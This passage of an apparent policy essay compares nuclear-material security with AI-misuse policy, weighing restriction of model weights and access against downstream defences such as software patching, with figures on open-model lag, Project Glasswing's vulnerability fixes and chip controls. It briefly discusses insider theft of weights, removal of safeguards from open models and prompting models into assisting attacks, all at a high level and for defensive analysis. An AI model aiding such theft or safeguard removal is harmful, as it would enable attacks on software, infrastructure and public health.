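All these calculations assume that somebody is likely to try. Brian Michael Jenkins, an American terrorism researcher, wrote in 1975 that terrorists want a large audience rather than many deaths. If that is right, few groups would want a nuclear bomb, and spending on guards and detectors would be hard to justify. Ellingsen noted that many analysts, including Jenkins, have since questioned this view. Al-Qaeda's attempts to buy nuclear material are good evidence that the view was wrong about at least one group.

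Doubts about the threat most weaken the case for expensive measures, whether at the source or at the border. By Bakir and von Winterfeldt's figures, buying more plastic monitors is worthwhile only if the chance of an attempt through an official entry point is above about 3% a decade. Removing the fresh fuel from Vinca cost so little that it would be worthwhile even if the threat were much less likely. But if John Mueller's estimate of one attack in three billion years is right, the expected loss from even a $4 trillion attack is only about $1,300 a year, less than the cost of employing one guard.

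In 2024, the National Academies committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear bomb, but thought that the number of groups with a motive for some kind of nuclear or radiological attack was probably growing. It advised the government to keep counterterrorism a strategic priority and to review agency budgets to see whether competition with other great powers was drawing money away from that work. It also recommended measures at the source, including closer checks for extremism among people with security clearances and continued American leadership on nuclear security abroad.

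The committee also found that no single agency was in charge, so the White House would have to coordinate the work. It has had more offices to coordinate since April 2026, when Congress broke up the Department of Homeland Security's office for these weapons.

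## The parallel argument about AI models: restricting access or defending against misuse

The choice between guarding a danger at its source and catching it later also arises with artificial intelligence. An AI model could help someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough computer chips can run it. Gating is anything the developer does to restrict access, such as guarding the weights, checking who the users are, or releasing the model only to chosen organisations. Downstream defence instead protects whatever someone might attack with the model's help, such as software or public health.

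The case for restricting access to AI models is much like Bunn's case for guarding nuclear material. A developer knows where its model's weights are, but after a theft they could be running on any suitable computer in the world, and misuse would look much like ordinary computing until an attack began.

### The comparison and its critics

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, made this case in a 2025 strategy paper that compared AI chips with fissile material. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner described their plan for keeping dangerous models from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure model weights, and safeguards would make each model less likely to help with an attack.

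These measures block different routes to misuse. Someone without a dangerous model could train one, steal one, or use prompts to get a developer's own model to help, and even perfect security for the weights would not prevent the last of these. A thief who steals weights still needs chips to run them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that automating forbidden AI research would usually take both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips, so denying either would usually be enough.

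Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agreed that the danger is real and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she objected to the goal of indefinitely preventing dangerous models from spreading. She thought this would fail and that governments would have to become increasingly intrusive as they tried.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had a similar view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that nuclear controls had been enormously costly, but that governments could at least partly enforce them because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They saw no such physical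 bottleneck for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), rejected the nuclear framework altogether as a distraction from practical rules for particular industries.

These critics mostly have in mind stopping more countries from building nuclear weapons. Comparing a gated model with a guarded vault, or a software patch with a border detector, takes the analogy further than they did.

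### Weights are easy to copy

Stealing uranium reduces the stock, even if the records are too poor to show it. Because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, the developer cannot discover the theft by checking inventory and has to detect the copying itself.

The size of the weights file makes it harder to steal over a network. If the weights fill two terabytes and the machines that hold them can send out no more than ten gigabytes a day, a thief using that connection would need 200 days. Security staff would have many chances to notice the theft, as a working exit monitor might have done at Luch. But an insider could carry the weights out on a storage device in one trip.

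Recovering stolen model weights is close to hopeless because they can be copied. Police who seize a stolen kilogram of uranium end the threat from that material, but a seized hard drive may hold only one of many copies. If ten copies exist and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they have about a 35% chance of finding all ten. With a hundred copies, the chance falls to about 0.003%. The black-market sellers Bunn describes also had to find a buyer for each lot of material, whereas someone who posts a model's weights online makes them available to everyone at once.

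The argument for guarding the source is therefore stronger for weights than for uranium, because interdiction can do almost nothing after a leak. Security also has to be ready before the developer makes the model, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States both produced nuclear material for years before they protected it properly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

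### How soon others catch up

Terrorists can't make highly enriched uranium or train a leading AI model, but they don't need to train one if somebody else publishes the weights of an equally good model. No holder of weapons-usable material gives it away to anyone who asks, while several AI companies give away their model weights as part of their business. Once the weights are public, there is no longer a source to guard. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that users can also remove the model's safeguards. The developer cannot see what they do with the model on their own machines.

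Toner's main argument is that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular level of ability gets much cheaper. A policy aimed at the most advanced developers can therefore focus on a few huge computing centres, but a policy against terrorists has to restrict a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack the power grid, and more and more people can afford to train a model that reaches it.

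Toner asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could control the big enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way. With AI, she wrote, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

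The time open models take to match closed ones is now fairly well measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. The research group Epoch AI also compared general ability, as did Mozilla, which favours open models, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, each compared cyber ability alone.

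| Measured by | Ability | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in cyber skills matters most for attacks on software, and it is longer than the general gap. It may be shrinking, since AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. An average can also hide a large difference in skill. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

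Raschka pointed out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. The time between a developer finishing a model and a terrorist getting access to an equally good open one can therefore be longer than the lag between the two public releases.

Rivals can catch up sooner by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this. Restricting access to a model's answers could delay an open equivalent considerably if rivals rely heavily on distillation, but by less if it is a minor factor in how they catch up.

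American companies' lead also limits how long they can wait. In the passage on the training delay, Amodei wrote that they were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland was mainly concerned with losing control of superintelligent AI, a danger that Toner expressly left out of her argument. A few months might be enough to fix a lot of software but not nearly enough to solve that problem.

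### What nine months are worth

Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the appearance of a leading model and the wide availability of equivalent ones. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supported limited restrictions on access to lengthen the period, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparations start sooner.

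An invented example shows how much the delay might help defenders. Suppose a new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer gives it only to defenders, who fix 200 flaws a month. When another company publishes an equally good open model nine months later, defenders have fixed 1,800 flaws, leaving 1,200 for attackers to find. If the developer had released the model to everyone at the start, attackers could have looked for all 3,000 on the first day.

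The danger depends on how many flaws attackers can find and how long those flaws stay open. One flaw open to attackers for one month counts as one flaw-month. Clearing 3,000 flaws at 200 a month takes 15 months, and on average half of them are open during that time, so immediate release produces 1,500 × 15 = 22,500 flaw-months. After a nine-month restriction, the remaining 1,200 take six months to clear, which produces 600 × 6 = 3,600. If defenders work at the same pace throughout, the fraction of the danger that remains is:

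*remaining fraction = (1 − fixes per month × months of restriction ÷ total flaws)²*

The next table changes the length of the restriction and the pace of the work.

| Case | Flaws left when the open model appears | Flaw-months with immediate release | Flaw-months with restriction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months, 200 fixes a month | 1,200 | 22,500 | 3,600 | 84% |
| Four months, 200 fixes a month | 2,200 | 22,500 | 12,100 | 46% |
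| Nine months, 50 fixes a month | 2,550 | 90,000 | 65,025 | 28% |
| Nine months at 100 fixes a month, then 200 | 2,100 | 22,500 | 11,025 | 51% |
| Nine months, no fixes until the open model appears | 3,000 | 22,500 | 22,500 | None |

In the fourth case, restricting access to the model still halves the danger, even though it slows repairs because fewer defenders have the model. In the last case, the restriction only delays the same danger by nine months.

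The formula multiplies the length of the delay by the pace of repair, so the two matter equally. A nine-month delay with 50 fixes a month reduces the danger by the same proportion as a delay of about ten weeks with 200 fixes a month. Gating and downstream defence therefore make each other more valuable, as quick alarms and search teams do after a nuclear theft.

The example treats every flaw as equally useful, although an attacker needs only one good way in. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep writing and the existing ones that this model missed but the next may find, so each big advance starts another race between attackers and defenders.

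### What defenders did with the time in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, from the general public. It instead gave access to about 50 organisations that look after important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more joined in June. The company also admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release.

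Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the limited release as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. This amounts to Toner's adaptation buffer. If the six-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match its cyber ability around October or November 2026. It might take longer, because AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

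Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, the free shared code that most other software depends on. The table gives the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
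| Flaws that maintainers are known to have fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If nearly all of these fixes came after April, the pace was roughly 90 a month, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take more than four years. By the formula, fixing 90 a month during a buffer of six and a half months would reduce the danger from these flaws by only about 22%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since many reports were recent. Anthropic did not open a free scanning service to open-source projects until October.

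VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used a lower figure of 217 fixes and called the result a failure. The number had risen by only 15 in two months, it found, while the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explained that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows a maintainer has released. KIberblick also noted that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

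Neither count covers the partners' own products. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but companies often fix their own software without announcing it. The public figures therefore understate what Glasswing achieved, by an unknown amount.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributed the backlog to a shortage of human reviewers. Sending unchecked reports straight to maintainers shifts the reviewing to volunteers, who may have less time for it. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine reports.

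AI could speed up the repairs too, but it has been less reliable at fixing hard flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every known line of attack without breaking something else. The test covered only difficult cases, so simpler repairs may go much better.

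By October, Anthropic (2026) had conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the restriction worked, that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that attackers had not got round to them. The record so far shows that a developer can give defenders some extra months, but that defenders found it hard to use that time well.

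### A patch compared with a detector

A software patch protects every computer that installs it, no matter where the attacker is or which model found the flaw, whereas a radiation monitor stops only smugglers who pass through it. Easy copying is what makes stolen weights so dangerous, but it also helps defenders, because one maintainer's patch can reach millions of machines at almost no cost.

Users still have to install the patch, and Anthropic warns that a fix counted in its figures may not have spread widely. Attackers can also look for another flaw, much as a smuggler looks for another crossing. A hospital that has fixed nine of its ten serious software flaws may still be easy to break into, so defenders also need backups and ways to contain an intruder.

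Kapoor and Narayanan based much of their optimism on history. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and have fuller access to them. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that the change was not smooth, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites when viruses first spread over the internet. They expected AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk as well.

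Open models can help with defence too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thought the benefits were overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

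Resilience also requires more work from governments than gating does. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that it takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. A rule for a few AI companies is much easier to introduce. But they worried that one technical advance that made training much cheaper could defeat a defence with a single chokepoint, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

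### Watching who uses a model

A developer can sell access to a model without handing over its weights by running it on the developer's own computers and sending customers only the answers, much as the owner of a reactor sells electricity and keeps the fuel. The developer can also read requests, block some of them and close accounts. No supplier of highly enriched uranium can monitor a customer's use of it in this way, or make the uranium stop working.

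In October 2026, Anthropic's generally available models blocked most cyber work, but security professionals who passed its checks could apply for one of three tiers with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI had taken a similar step on 30 April, when it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, as AppSec Santa (2026) reported.

Requests are often ambiguous, because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw. Blocking such requests from unvetted users also blocks honest programmers, and vetting everyone takes time. A small school district is less likely than a bank to have someone who can apply for access.

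Each extra user also adds some risk. Suppose 200 organisations have access to a restricted model, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider use it through carelessness, hacking or a dishonest employee. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63%. This is serious, but much less serious than if 200 organisations each held a copy of the weights, because the developer can cancel a misused account.

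Distillation weakens this advantage. A customer can use a model's answers to train another model, whereas nobody can turn electricity back into reactor fuel. Limiting release to a few hundred vetted users also helps here, because it gives rivals far fewer answers to collect than a release open to anyone.

### Chips

AI chips resemble nuclear material more closely than model weights do. They are physical objects that nobody can copy over the internet, and few companies can make the best ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared them with enrichment capacity, which few countries have had on an industrial scale. It put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing supply at more than two thirds.

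The same article argued that the important similarities end there, because nuclear technology has fairly clear lines between peaceful and military use and AI has none. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%, but cannot tell from a chip whether it will be used to design medicines or to attack computers.

Chips also differ from uranium because people can use them remotely. Uranium has to reach the bomb-maker, but a company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing any chips. Export controls that cover only chip shipments therefore miss this use.

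Toner thought chip controls were useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters that train leading models, which may need hundreds of thousands of chips. Such controls restrict rival developers and have little direct effect on terrorists, but they can help against terrorists indirectly by delaying the first open model with a dangerous ability. If chip controls lengthened the wait in the earlier example from six months to nine, the flaw-months would fall from 8,100 to 3,600.

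The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues the opposite. As open models spread and people get better at combining them with other tools, it expects adversaries' access to computing power to matter less than whether defenders have hardened their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan considered chip controls a modest measure over which reasonable people can disagree, but thought them much less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from the public.

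### Attacks that also need physical materials

A software attack needs only a computer, but a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted governments to intervene at the stages where attackers need these things. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, and laboratories can keep track of dangerous substances. These measures are downstream defences against misuse of an AI model, but they also secure biological material at its source, so there is still a physical source to protect if the model's weights are not kept secure.

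Some other biological defences take longer to build than any buffer is likely to last. Toner suggested stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains of a virus. A government might build the stockpile in nine months, but the vaccines would almost certainly take longer. In 2025 she thought this work should begin because models were already close to helping novices make known pathogens.

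Nuclear terrorism is the clearest example of an attack that an AI model cannot make possible by itself, because the attackers would still have to get uranium or plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warned that a capable model running on local hardware could be an ideal assistant for a group seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody would be able to detect the misuse.

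Suppose such a model raised the chance that a group with nuclear material could produce a working bomb to 60%, from 40% in Bunn's example. An attempt would then succeed 8.4% of the time, up from 5.6%, and the ten-year risk of an attack would rise from 29% to 41%. Bunn's security upgrades would reduce the success rate to 4.7%, below the original 5.6%, even if the group had the model.
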